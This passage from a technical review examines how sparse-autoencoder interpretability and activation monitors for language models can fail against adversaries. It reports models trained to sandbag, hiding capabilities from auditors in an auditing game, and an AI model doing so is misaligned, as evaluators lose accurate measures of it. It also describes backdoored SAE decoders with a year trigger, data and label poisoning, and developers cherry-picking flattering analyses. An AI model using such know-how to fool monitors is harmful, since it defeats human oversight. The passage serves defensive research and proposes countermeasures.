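| Activation probes, Google DeepMind | No | Detecting misuse in user-facing versions of Gemini |
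| Natural language autoencoders, Anthropic | No | Auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before release |
| Turn-averaged SAE, Anthropic's fellows | Yes | Research on characterising transcripts |

The Anthropic probe scores every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the more compute-intensive classifier. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the combined system flagged 0.05% of queries. Kramár and colleagues wrote that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the monitor, and they presented their probes as a supplement to measures that act on whole user accounts.

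Both companies have also moved away from trying to explain models completely. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress directly. A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, from breaking models down into interpretable components to safety work that could bring benefits within 6 to 18 months.

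Lindsey's main argument for monitoring activations is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so text monitors can catch less. Anthropic found this in Claude Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of Anthropic's production monitors now rely on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey writes that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

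In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation vector in words and a second to rebuild the vector from the description. A natural language autoencoder has no latents, so flip rates and top-k overlap don't apply to it. Joint success still applies, provided the evaluator first decides which differences between two descriptions would change a reviewer's conclusion.

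The SAE results are more directly relevant to linear probes. A probe and a JumpReLU latent both compute w · h + b and compare it with a threshold, so the active margin and the arithmetic of repeated attempts apply to both. But developers train a probe's w on labelled examples of what they want to catch and can add examples it missed, while an SAE learns each latent's w by reconstructing activations, and people label the latents afterwards. A deployed probe's low miss rate is therefore not evidence that a latent with a suitable label would do as well, and an unstable list of latents does not show that a probe on the same activations would fail.

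## When the adversary supplies data or the dictionary

A user can change only the text that goes into a model, but a supplier acts earlier and doesn't need to see the conversations a monitor will later read. Many people who use SAEs download the dictionary and its labels from someone else, and the language model learned from web text written by strangers. A supplier can therefore provide four things, and each can corrupt one or more links between a text and the conclusion people draw from it.

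| What the supplier provides | Link it can corrupt | Would rewording the inputs reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Text that trains the language model | From text to activations | Only if the test texts include the affected words or topics |
| Text that trains the SAE | From activations to latents | It can reveal unreliable latents, but not missing ones |
| Example texts for writing labels | From latents to labels | Only if the test compares each latent's activity with its label |
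| The finished SAE file | Encoder: from activations to latents. Decoder: from latents back to the model | Encoder: only if the test texts include the affected content. Decoder: no |

A paraphrase test compares two texts using the same model, dictionary and labels, so it misses any tampering that affects both texts in the same way.

### An altered decoder

Of the four, only the finished file seems to have a published direct attack on an SAE. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) considers a supplier who alters a public SAE and publishes the new version. The user controls the prompts, the language model and the software that runs it, and may test the SAE before using it. The supplier can study the same model and SAE in advance but has no access after publication. The supplier wants the model to behave in a chosen way whenever the user inserts the SAE, replacing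 h with ĥ.

The researchers altered only the decoder. Changing W_dec by ΔW and b_dec by Δb changes the reconstruction by

ĥ′ − ĥ = ΔW z + Δb,

but z stays the same, because it depends only on h and the encoder. Flip rates, feature sensitivity and top-k overlap depend only on z. On activations from the original model, the altered SAE therefore gets exactly the same scores as the original SAE.

Measuring the latents with the SAE inserted doesn't help either. The SAE replaces one layer's output, but the activations it reads depend only on earlier layers, so its latents on a fixed text are the same with or without the insertion. They can differ only once the model has generated different words.

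The researchers chose a harmless test behaviour, which was adding an unrequested line to code to print "Hello World". They used 139 tasks from HumanEval, a set of short programming problems with automatic tests. The models never added the line on their own or with the original SAEs inserted, but they did with the altered SAEs at every layer.

| Model | Layers | Success rate, lowest to highest | Median | Change in loss recovered, points | Largest rise in reconstruction error |
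|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 84.2% to 98.6% | 92.4% | 0.0 to +0.4 | 0.5% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 28 | 66.9% to 95.0% | 87.8% | −16.3 to −1.1 | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 50.4% to 97.8% | 88.1% | −0.5 to −0.2 | 2.8% |

Loss recovered measures how well the model still predicts text when ĥ replaces h. It is 100% if the predictions are as good as with h and 0% if they are as bad as with the activations set to zero. The last two columns cover only three layers per model, which the researchers picked partly for their high success rates.

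The alteration barely changed these scores on Gemma and Llama. The largest drop was at layer 19 of Qwen, from 76.8% to 60.5%. A buyer who had the original SAE would notice this drop, but a buyer without the original might not, since the unaltered Qwen SAEs scored only 21.5% and 63.8% at the other two layers.

Two SAEBench metrics that delete latents, and so depend on the decoder, also barely changed. The score for removing a spurious cue changed by at most 0.041, and the score for damaging one classifier but not others changed by at most 0.011. Both changes are below the significance thresholds in Chanin's audit. The audit covered other SAEs, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that ordinary evaluation noise could hide the alteration.

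Coding performance was an even worse guide. Compared with the original SAEs, the share of tasks solved fell by a median of 1.4 points for Gemma and 0.4 for Qwen, but rose by 12.2 points for Llama. The original Llama SAEs had cut the model's score from 67.6% to a median of 20.1%, and the retraining reversed some of that loss. A buyer who compared the two versions on coding would usually have preferred the altered one.

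Ahlers and colleagues also trained decoders to add the line only when the prompt gave the current year as 2024, not 2023. At layer 6 of Gemma, the model behaved as intended in both years on 98.6% of tasks. Most layers did much worse, with medians of 9% to 14% across the three models. The researchers trained each decoder once and did not look for the strongest attack, so a determined supplier might do better.

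The attack's main limit is that an SAE used only for reading never passes its output ĥ back to the model. An auditor who lists the active latents gets the same list from the altered SAE as from the original, and the model's behaviour doesn't change. The attack matters to people who insert the SAE into the model, whether to steer it by strengthening or weakening latents or to block jailbreaks, as Saiyed and colleagues did.

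To corrupt a reading, the supplier would have to alter the encoder or the labels. It is unknown how far someone could alter an encoder without spoiling its evaluation scores, but there is an analogy in research on influence scores, which estimate how much each training example contributed to a model's predictions. In *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024) assume an adversary who trains the model but leaves the data alone, which corresponds to controlling the SAE file rather than its training text. They trained simple image classifiers whose accuracy was within 3 points of an honestly trained one's, and moved a randomly chosen training image to the top of the influence ranking in 64% to 88% of attempts, depending on the dataset. They also proved that some examples can't be moved to the top, whatever the model. Their classifiers are far smaller than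 most SAEs, but the result shows that two models can perform almost equally well and have different explanations.

### How far latents depend on the training text

An SAE learns latents for what its training text contains, so a supplier could weaken a dictionary by leaving a subject out. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives an example without an adversary by comparing two SAEs for the small chat model Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. Both had the same settings and 400 million training tokens, but one learned from general text, mostly from the web, and the other from conversations with chatbots.

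The test concerned the model's "refusal direction", which is the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless instructions. A single latent from the chat SAE approximated this direction better than 32 latents combined from the general-text SAE. The closest latent in the general-text SAE seemed to respond to any mention of harm, such as the word "bomb", rather than to a harmful request. The SAE's training text mattered more than the version of the model it was trained on. An SAE trained on chat text with the base version of Qwen captured the refusal direction better than one trained on general text with the chat version.

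Standard scores barely reflected this gap. On chat text, loss recovered was 96.2% for the chat SAE and 95.1% for the general-text SAE. Paraphrase tests could miss it too, because they can't measure a flip rate for a latent the dictionary never learned. The evidence comes from one small model and one SAE per dataset, but the post cites similar results, including one where training on extra text about biological weapons gave an SAE more latents on that subject. Removing such text would presumably result in fewer.

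The amount of training text also affects which latents an SAE learns. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small random samples of activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one SAE design on Gemma 2 2B, 2% of latents closely matched the reference at 5 million tokens, and 29% did at 50 million. Reconstruction was only modestly worse than the reference's at 5 million tokens and nearly the same at 50 million.

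Ghosh and colleagues also proved that an SAE trained on a random sample eventually learns the same latents as one trained on all the data. The proof assumes, among other things, that both SAEs minimise the same average loss over the same kind of data and that there is only one best dictionary. A supplier who deliberately selects the text breaks the first condition, so adding more of the same text would not bring the two dictionaries closer together.

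Selecting training data can raise a dictionary's score on one metric and lower it on another, even when no one intends harm. When researchers chose activations for variety instead of at random, reconstruction got worse, but scores for automatically written labels improved in 79% of comparisons. A buyer who judged only by label scores would often have preferred the dictionary trained on the selected data.

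Unusual training text can also make the latents less reproducible. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random seed. For Pythia 2.8B, the two SAEs shared 29% of their latents when trained on text the model had generated, but only 13% when trained on FLAN, a collection of instructions and answers. In other models, training on the model's own text had no such advantage over training on web text, so reproducibility seems to suffer when the text is unlike anything the model usually handles.

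None of these studies involved deliberate poisoning. No published study seems to have measured the effect of planting misleading text in an SAE's training data, so the argument that such an attack could work is based on analogy.

### What an outsider can plant

The closest analogy is the poisoning of language models. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated comments on copies of real web pages to estimate how much text an outsider could get into training data by posting comments. About 3.4% of pages had comments, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the filters that developers use. Multiplying these rates gives 0.13%, the estimated share of pages through which a planted comment would reach the training data.

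The study cites an earlier finding that 250 documents can be enough to plant a backdoor in a language model. At a success rate of 0.13%, an outsider would have to try about 190,000 pages to place that many, which is feasible with automated posting. The effect on the finished model is less certain. Graf and colleagues trained models on comments that favoured one company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus. Instruction tuning weakened the resulting preference, especially in larger models. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept under 15%.

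Poisoning a language model doesn't necessarily make an interpretation of it wrong. If the poisoned model favours Boeing, a latent showing that preference describes the model accurately. But if the SAE's training text rarely triggers the planted behaviour, the dictionary may have no latent for it.

An outsider would find it much harder to get documents into the SAE's training text than into the language model's, because SAEs learn from far less text. Suppose 250 planted documents end up in a collection of a billion, and the SAE trains on a random half million. The SAE's sample would contain 0.125 planted documents on average, and the chance that it contains any is about 12%. Someone who chooses the SAE's training text is a more realistic adversary.

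### The examples behind a label

A supplier can also change people's conclusions without changing the model or the SAE, because labels depend on which texts the labeller sees. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the ten sentences that most strongly activated each neuron they studied in BERT, an early language model. For one neuron, the top sentences from a question-and-answer website were questions about the meaning of songs, while those from Wikipedia passages began with dates and described events. Across four collections of text, the neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns each.

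A supplier who wanted a certain label could therefore sometimes get it just by choosing the collection. The problem may be smaller for SAE latents, which are each meant to respond to one thing, but it doesn't disappear. Karne tested public labels for Gemma 3 27B that described a topic or meaning. Latents with these labels missed the same content in Serbian up to four times as often as in reworded English, and nothing in the labels indicated this. Because Karne chose the latents by their activity on English and Russian text, the fourfold gap is probably an upper bound.

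The effect of poisoning the examples used for labelling seems to have been measured directly only in image models. In *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) changed less than 10% of the images used to label neurons, altering each pixel by at most about 1.6% of its range. In the later layers of two networks, this changed the labels of more than 80% of the neurons they targeted. Forcing a particular wrong label was harder, and succeeded for 32% to 57% of neurons in the later layers even with slightly larger changes. Random noise too faint to see also changed up to 28% of the descriptions from one labelling method, so some of these labels were fragile even without an attack.

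These percentages don't carry over to text, where nobody can make an invisible change of 1.6%. A supplier of text examples would have to add, remove or reword whole passages. However, the share of the collection that changes may matter little, because if a labeller reads only the ten strongest examples, those ten texts determine the label however large the collection is.

### Tests that fit a supplier

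The simplest check is to compare the file's hash, a short code computed from its contents, with one from the original publisher. In practice, any change to the file changes the hash, so this would reveal an altered copy of a public SAE, but it can't show whether the original publisher was honest. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends hashes for model files, along with digital signatures, builds that others can reproduce, and lists of each model's components. Recording the hash next to each robustness score also ties the score to one version of the dictionary, so others can detect whether a supplier swapped the file after the test.

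The integrity check has to include the labels. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) notes that such checks rarely cover text files such as templates and configuration data, and a list of labels is also a text file. Swapping two labels would change an auditor's conclusions without changing any weight in the SAE. Malware scans look for malicious code, whereas an altered decoder differs only in its numbers. The security company JFrog reported about 100 harmful models on the sharing platform Hugging Face, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), but these contained ordinary malicious code.

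Buyers who plan to insert an SAE should also compare the model's outputs with and without it. Even at the layer with the lowest success rate, 50.4%, someone who reads the code from ten independent coding tasks would have a 99.9% chance of finding the "Hello World" line. Test scores alone would not be enough, because a program containing the extra line can still pass its tests. The buyer also needs a trusted SAE for comparison, since the original Llama SAEs changed the model's behaviour a great deal even without tampering.

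A conditional backdoor is harder to find. At layer 6 of Gemma, the line appeared on none of the 139 tasks that gave the year as 2023, so a buyer who never tried 2024 would probably have seen nothing. Ahlers and colleagues suggest varying details that shouldn't affect the answer, such as dates and formatting, but they tested no defence. Many of the conditional decoders would be easier to detect because they also inserted the line when the year was 2023. On Llama, the median rate of these unwanted insertions was 49.6%.

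Comparing the supplied SAE with an independently trained one is a better check on behaviour than on individual latents. Results from Ghosh and colleagues suggest that a buyer could train an SAE usable for the insertion test on 50 million tokens or fewer. But Paulo and Belrose found that changing only the seed can change most of an SAE's latents. Most of the buyer's latents therefore wouldn't match even an honest supplier's, so a missing latent is weak evidence of tampering.

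A buyer can instead test for an important concept, as in the refusal example. The buyer trains an SAE on text about that concept, then counts how many latents this SAE and the supplier's each need to represent it equally well. If the buyer's SAE needs one latent and the supplier's needs more than 32, the supplier's dictionary is a poor choice for monitoring that concept, whether or not anyone intended this.

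To check the supplier's labels, the buyer can collect new activating texts from a source the supplier didn't choose and write new labels from them. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes relabelling a latent from ten documents that activate it and ten that don't. The buyer can then test whether the old or new label better predicts the latent's activity on a third set of texts. Honest labels also vary with the examples and the model that writes them, so the buyer should relabel each latent several times to measure the normal variation. The new texts should come from the setting where the monitor will run, because a label written and tested only on English would have passed this check in Karne's study and still failed in Serbian.

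## When the adversary is the developer

A developer that wants a model to look safe can run many sound analyses and publish the most favourable one, because it decides which interpretations outsiders see. It may not need to tamper with anything. Rewording the inputs would not reveal this selection, because the published interpretation may be stable under rewording.

### The case against explanations from an interested party

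*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative contexts from adversarial ones. In a cooperative context, everyone wants the same thing, as when a company debugs its own model. In an adversarial context, the parties' interests conflict. For example, an applicant who is refused a loan may want to contest the decision, while the bank wants an explanation that nobody can contest.

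Their argument concerns explanations of single decisions by classifiers that use tables of personal data. It runs as follows:

1. The provider gains from making the decision hard to challenge.
2. An explanation can only mention what the classifier's data contain. If smoking caused a disease but the data list only age and blood pressure, the explanation may blame age.
3. A complicated classifier has no unique true reason for a decision. LIME and a similar method called SHAP both score the importance of each input, but they define importance differently.
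4. The provider can therefore choose among many plausible explanations by changing the method, its settings, the classifier or the reference data.
5. An outsider can't show that the choice was wrong, because there is no correct explanation to compare it with.

Small experiments support the third and fourth steps. On a German credit dataset, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different changes per person that would have reversed the decision. On diabetes data, two classifiers agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even when the predictions matched.

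They conclude that an examiner who can query the classifier should test its decisions directly and ignore the explanations.

### Which premises apply to dictionaries

Developers have the same incentive with sparse dictionaries as with LIME whenever a regulator or customer relies on the interpretation. The vocabulary is limited here too, since an interpretation can only include concepts for which the dictionary has a latent. Developers probably have more freedom to choose with dictionaries, because each one involves more decisions than a LIME explanation does.

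The claim that no correct explanation exists applies only partly to sparse dictionaries. Anyone with the model and the SAE can test whether a latent labelled "insider trading" activates on new texts about insider trading, and can suppress it to see whether the model's output changes. An auditor can therefore show that a claim about an individual latent is wrong. It is less likely that any one dictionary is the correct one to use. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the activations rather than a universal list of the model's features.

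The advice to ignore explanations and test decisions is the hardest part to apply to language models. It works for a loan classifier because the examiner can submit thousands of invented applicants. A language model may behave differently when tested, which gives auditors a reason to examine its internals. But the advice's narrower point, that the examiner should design and run the analysis, still applies.

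### What the developer can choose

*Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) describes how a provider can select an explanation without changing the model or its data. Each of the paper's three strategies has a counterpart for dictionaries.

| Strategy | Older explanation methods | Sparse dictionaries |
|---|---|---|
| Switch technique | List the changes that would reverse a decision instead of scoring inputs | Use another SAE design or read another layer |
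| Change the settings | Alter the number of altered inputs that LIME samples | Alter the width, the active budget or the threshold for counting a latent as active |
| Rerun until the result suits | Draw new LIME samples | Train with a new seed or write labels from new examples |

The selected explanation is still technically correct. For one rejected applicant in an Australian credit dataset, one algorithm gave the lack of a bank account as the obstacle and another gave the lack of other investments, and the bank could truthfully report either.

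Six layers, three widths, three active budgets and five seeds give a developer 270 dictionaries to choose from. If a worrying latent appears in the readings of 95% of them, about 13 dictionaries still lack it, and the developer needs only one of those to report a reading without it. Training 270 SAEs on a large model is expensive, but the developer can also change the reading by writing new labels or choosing different test texts, which costs little.

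### Retraining with another seed

How much a developer gains from retraining with a new seed depends on how many latents reappear. Studies disagree widely on this, partly because they tested very different dictionaries. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE with only 15 latents on activations averaged over each sentence, to sort the steps in a model's reasoning into types, and then retrained it five times.

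| Study | Dictionary | Latents that recur |
|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | 131,000 latents, Llama 3 8B | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | 32,768 latents, Pythia 160M | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | 16,384 latents, GPT-2 | About 75% |
| Venhoff and colleagues | 15 latents, a 7B reasoning model | 93.3% |

All three studies required a cosine similarity of about 0.7 between matching latents. Paulo and Belrose applied this threshold to both the encoder and the decoder, while Gerasimov and colleagues applied it only to the decoder. This difference may explain some of the gap between 42% and 75%. Size probably matters too, since agreement in the Pythia experiments fell as the dictionary got wider or the active budget rose. Agreement improved with longer training.

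A figure of 93.3% means that on average 14 of the 15 latents recurred. Such a dictionary is reproducible but too coarse to include a latent as specific as insider trading. The test also held the layer and dictionary size fixed, whereas Venhoff and colleagues searched 60 combinations of the two for each model.

Across the 96 SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues trained, the 75% average combines many latents that recurred in nearly every run with a smaller group that recurred in almost none. A developer who wants a dictionary without a particular latent from the smaller group can usually get one by retraining once. If a latent recurs in 99% of runs, retraining ten times gives the developer only about a 10% chance of getting a dictionary without it.

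The unstable latents, which are easy to lose, also seem to matter less. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and their labels more often described fragments of words. Removing unstable latents worsened the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many to allow for this difference in frequency.

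This is only partly reassuring. A latent that matters in a few dangerous conversations would hardly affect the average prediction on ordinary text. Also, some latents that fail to recur in a second SAE are specific and well labelled. One found by Paulo and Belrose responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, with a label score of 0.865. Its closest match in the other SAE responded to short fragments inside words.

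Information about a concept can remain in the model's activations even when a dictionary loses the latent for it. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents of different SAEs span similar subspaces, even though the individual directions differ. An auditor with access to the activations could therefore train a probe for a concept that has no latent in the developer's dictionary.

High agreement between dictionaries can also be an artefact of shared initialisation. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes the stability of an earlier design, archetypal SAEs, to the compared SAEs having started from the same initial weights. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's team that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection used the same random seed. Agreement between a developer's own dictionaries is therefore weak evidence unless they were initialised independently.

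### Choosing a design

Changing the SAE's design can expose new concepts or hide ones that were visible before, as well as rearrange its latents. *Projecting Assumptions* (NeurIPS 2025) argues that every design builds in assumptions about how a model stores concepts, and that these assumptions determine which concepts the SAE can find.

The activation rules may explain this. A JumpReLU latent is active on everything to one side of a flat boundary set by its threshold. Suppose a model represents one concept by values between 2 and 3 along some direction, and other concepts by higher and lower values. No single JumpReLU latent can be active on that concept alone. A design with a different activation rule might isolate it.

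In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested how much an SAE's design affects its ability to recover known directions. They built artificial activations, each with 100 entries, from 3,200 directions and trained four SAE designs on them. When every direction was equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. A BatchTopK SAE recovered only three, although it explained about 67% of the variance in the activations.

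With more realistic frequencies, TopK recovered 43% of the artificial directions and the other three designs recovered 7% to 9%, though all four explained about 71% of the variance. Designs that reconstruct about equally well can therefore recover very different shares of the directions. These percentages don't carry over to language models, because the artificial directions were active independently of each other and real concepts are not.

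### Good scores from partly random dictionaries

A developer might answer that its dictionary passed the standard evaluations. To test how much passing proves, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with one part held at or near its random starting values. One version froze the decoder's directions, another froze the encoder's, and a "soft-frozen" version let each decoder direction move only while its cosine similarity to its starting point stayed at 0.8 or more.

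| Evaluation | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Predicting activations from labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Classifying texts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The soft-frozen SAEs were still partly trained. Their encoders were fully trained, and a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a learned component 0.6 times its length. When the decoder was completely fixed, the variance explained fell to 0.58, so this measure does detect some of what training adds.

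Korznikov and colleagues present the result as a criticism of the evaluations, not a verdict on SAEs. An auditor can therefore learn little from good benchmark scores about whether the model uses the developer's latents. If a developer has 50 dictionaries with similar scores, the scores can't justify choosing one over another.

### Choosing the labels

Labelling choices are the easiest for the developer to vary. Those that van der Ben and colleagues varied, such as the text corpus and the examples, together accounted for more of the variance in label scores than the SAE's design did, for every score and both models. For one score on Pythia-160M, the random draw of examples alone accounted for 59% of the variance and the design for less than 7%.

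Most of this did not show up in the average scores. Across four corpora, the average of another score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688, but the ranking of the latents changed a great deal. On three of the four scores, the ten best-labelled latents from one random draw overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as expected by chance, which is an average of 0.4 latents out of ten when there are roughly 250 to choose from.

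A developer's published list of "our ten most interpretable latents" is therefore close to a random selection, and the developer can redraw the examples until the list looks good. The developer can also redraw the examples for a single awkward latent, which might change its label from "deceiving the user" to "correcting a mistake".

### A developer who also trains the model

So far the model has stayed the same, but a developer can also change the model so that explanations of it look better while it behaves as before. Goethals and colleagues cite work in which biased classifiers kept making biased predictions even though LIME and SHAP explanations of them looked harmless.

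Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024) did something similar for image models in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*. Feature visualisation generates an image that strongly activates a chosen part of a network, and people use the image to judge what that part detects. The researchers replaced this image with one they had picked, without changing the network's architecture or greatly reducing its accuracy.

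One example from Bareeva and colleagues is the "assault rifle" feature of CLIP, a model that links images and text. An auditor who searched for dangerous features by visualisation alone would see a fabricated picture and might let the model pass. The altered feature was meant to keep its normal response to real images, so testing it on those could expose the mismatch between the picture and the response. The researchers also propose a simple way to recover what the feature really detects.

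People label latents from real texts rather than generated ones, so this manipulation doesn't apply directly. Earlier work cited by Bareeva and colleagues is a closer parallel, because it showed that further training can also change which real images activate a feature most. None of these experiments involved an SAE. The altered-decoder study did, but there the supplier changed the dictionary, not the model.

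### The sandbagging audit

The nearest test on language models is *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team trained five models, some of which sandbagged, meaning they hid a capability during an evaluation. A blue team had to identify those models without knowing how the red team had trained them. The researchers note that this setup represents a malicious developer trying to fool evaluators.

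The blue team classified one of five models correctly after 160 hours, and two after another 80 hours in which it could also train the models. Reading transcripts and varying prompts failed because the red team had trained a sandbagging model to imitate a weaker one. This weakens the advice to rely on testing decisions directly, at least when testing means only looking at outputs.

Inspecting the models' activations worked better but was still unreliable. Linear probes for deception gave correct signals on one sandbagging model, but the red team had also trained harmless models to use habits such as double negatives, which set off the probes. Someone who trains the model can therefore disrupt an activation monitor without changing the monitor itself.

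The blue team didn't use SAEs during the game, since training one for each model would have taken too long. Afterwards, the researchers applied a public SAE for Llama 3.3 70B to the two sandbagging models, both modified versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Some of the strongest latents had labels about programming errors, hedging and refusal. A latent labelled "The assistant acknowledging potential for incorrect information" was relatively more active during evaluations than in ordinary chat. However, it was not among the strongest, and its activity was only weakly related to the amount of sandbagging.

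Taylor and colleagues write that they "remain largely divided" on whether SAEs would have helped. Their analysis could not settle the question because they already knew which models were sandbagging, and some of their comparisons used versions of the models that the blue team never had. They also didn't test the harmless models from the game. In the unmodified Llama model, the strongest latent on the evaluations concerned refusing unethical requests, although the model had refused nothing. A blue team could have mistaken that for sandbagging.

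### Reporting a range

A single reading chosen by an interested developer shows only that at least one defensible analysis gives that result. A better measure is the range of results over all the defensible analyses. Let C be the set of reasonable combinations of layer, SAE, settings, labels and test texts, and let r(c) be the result of combination c, such as the share of conversations that the reading flags as deceptive. The range is

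[ min r(c), max r(c) ], over all c in C,

and it is useful to report alongside it the share of combinations that support the developer's conclusion.

Suppose a developer could defend using any of 24 dictionaries. Three of them flag no conversations as deceptive, 15 flag 1% to 2%, and six flag at least 5%. The developer can truthfully publish a result of zero by reporting one of the first three. An auditor who picks one dictionary at random has a 12.5% chance of getting zero, and an auditor who picks three has a 1 in 2,024 chance of getting zero from all of them. Having the auditor choose at random removes most of the developer's advantage, and nobody has to run all 24.

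It is hard to decide which dictionaries are "defensible" enough to include in C. A bad enough dictionary can miss anything, so a generous definition of C would make every range start at zero. It would also let an auditor hostile to the developer find a dictionary that flags deception in a harmless model. One remedy is to add conversations known to be deceptive or honest, and exclude any dictionary that fails to separate them. Another is to repeat the analysis with a partly random SAE. If the conclusion stays the same, it doesn't depend on the directions the dictionary learned.

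These exclusion rules are choices too, so the parties need to fix them before seeing any results. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of SAEs on networks that solve physics equations, is an example. Its researchers wrote their predictions, thresholds and scoring rules into the analysis code and stored a timestamped record with the code's hash before training the networks for the final test. The code then scored the test automatically.

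An adversarial developer could defeat preregistration by running the analysis in private first and registering only what worked. The auditor therefore has to supply something the developer couldn't have known, such as the test texts or the training seeds. The record should also include a hash of the model, so that the developer can't retrain it unnoticed between the audit and its release.

### When the developer is honest

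Most developers who use SAEs are probably not trying to deceive anyone. They study their own models to find problems, and in this cooperative context, having several explanations to choose from can help. Paulo and Belrose note that a single training run probably misses some interpretable latents, so a developer looking for problems has a reason to train several SAEs and examine them all.

Under this assumption, the experiments with manipulated models matter much less, but the results on seeds, scores and labels matter just as much because they don't depend on the developer's motive. Goethals and colleagues cite research in which most developers settled disagreements between explanations by arbitrary rules such as personal preference. Someone who tries several dictionaries and keeps the clearest one is also selecting an explanation, even if they don't mean to mislead.

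If scores are normally distributed across training runs, the best of ten runs will score about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. For the GPT-2 sensitivities that Huang and colleagues measured, the standard deviation between runs was about 0.04, so publishing the best of ten would add about 0.06, or two thirds of what their repair gained on held-out texts. Chanin found a similar problem in comparisons of designs. On several benchmark scores, the best of the same four variants was different for each of three training seeds.

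Selected examples can mislead even more than selected scores. Korznikov and colleagues found convincing latents among the best-labelled ones in their partly random SAEs, including one for "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals". A page of such examples would look much the same whether or not the SAE had learned its encoder. A random sample of latents would be more informative, because only about 30% of latents with a random encoder had label scores above 0.7, while the average for a fully trained SAE was 0.90.
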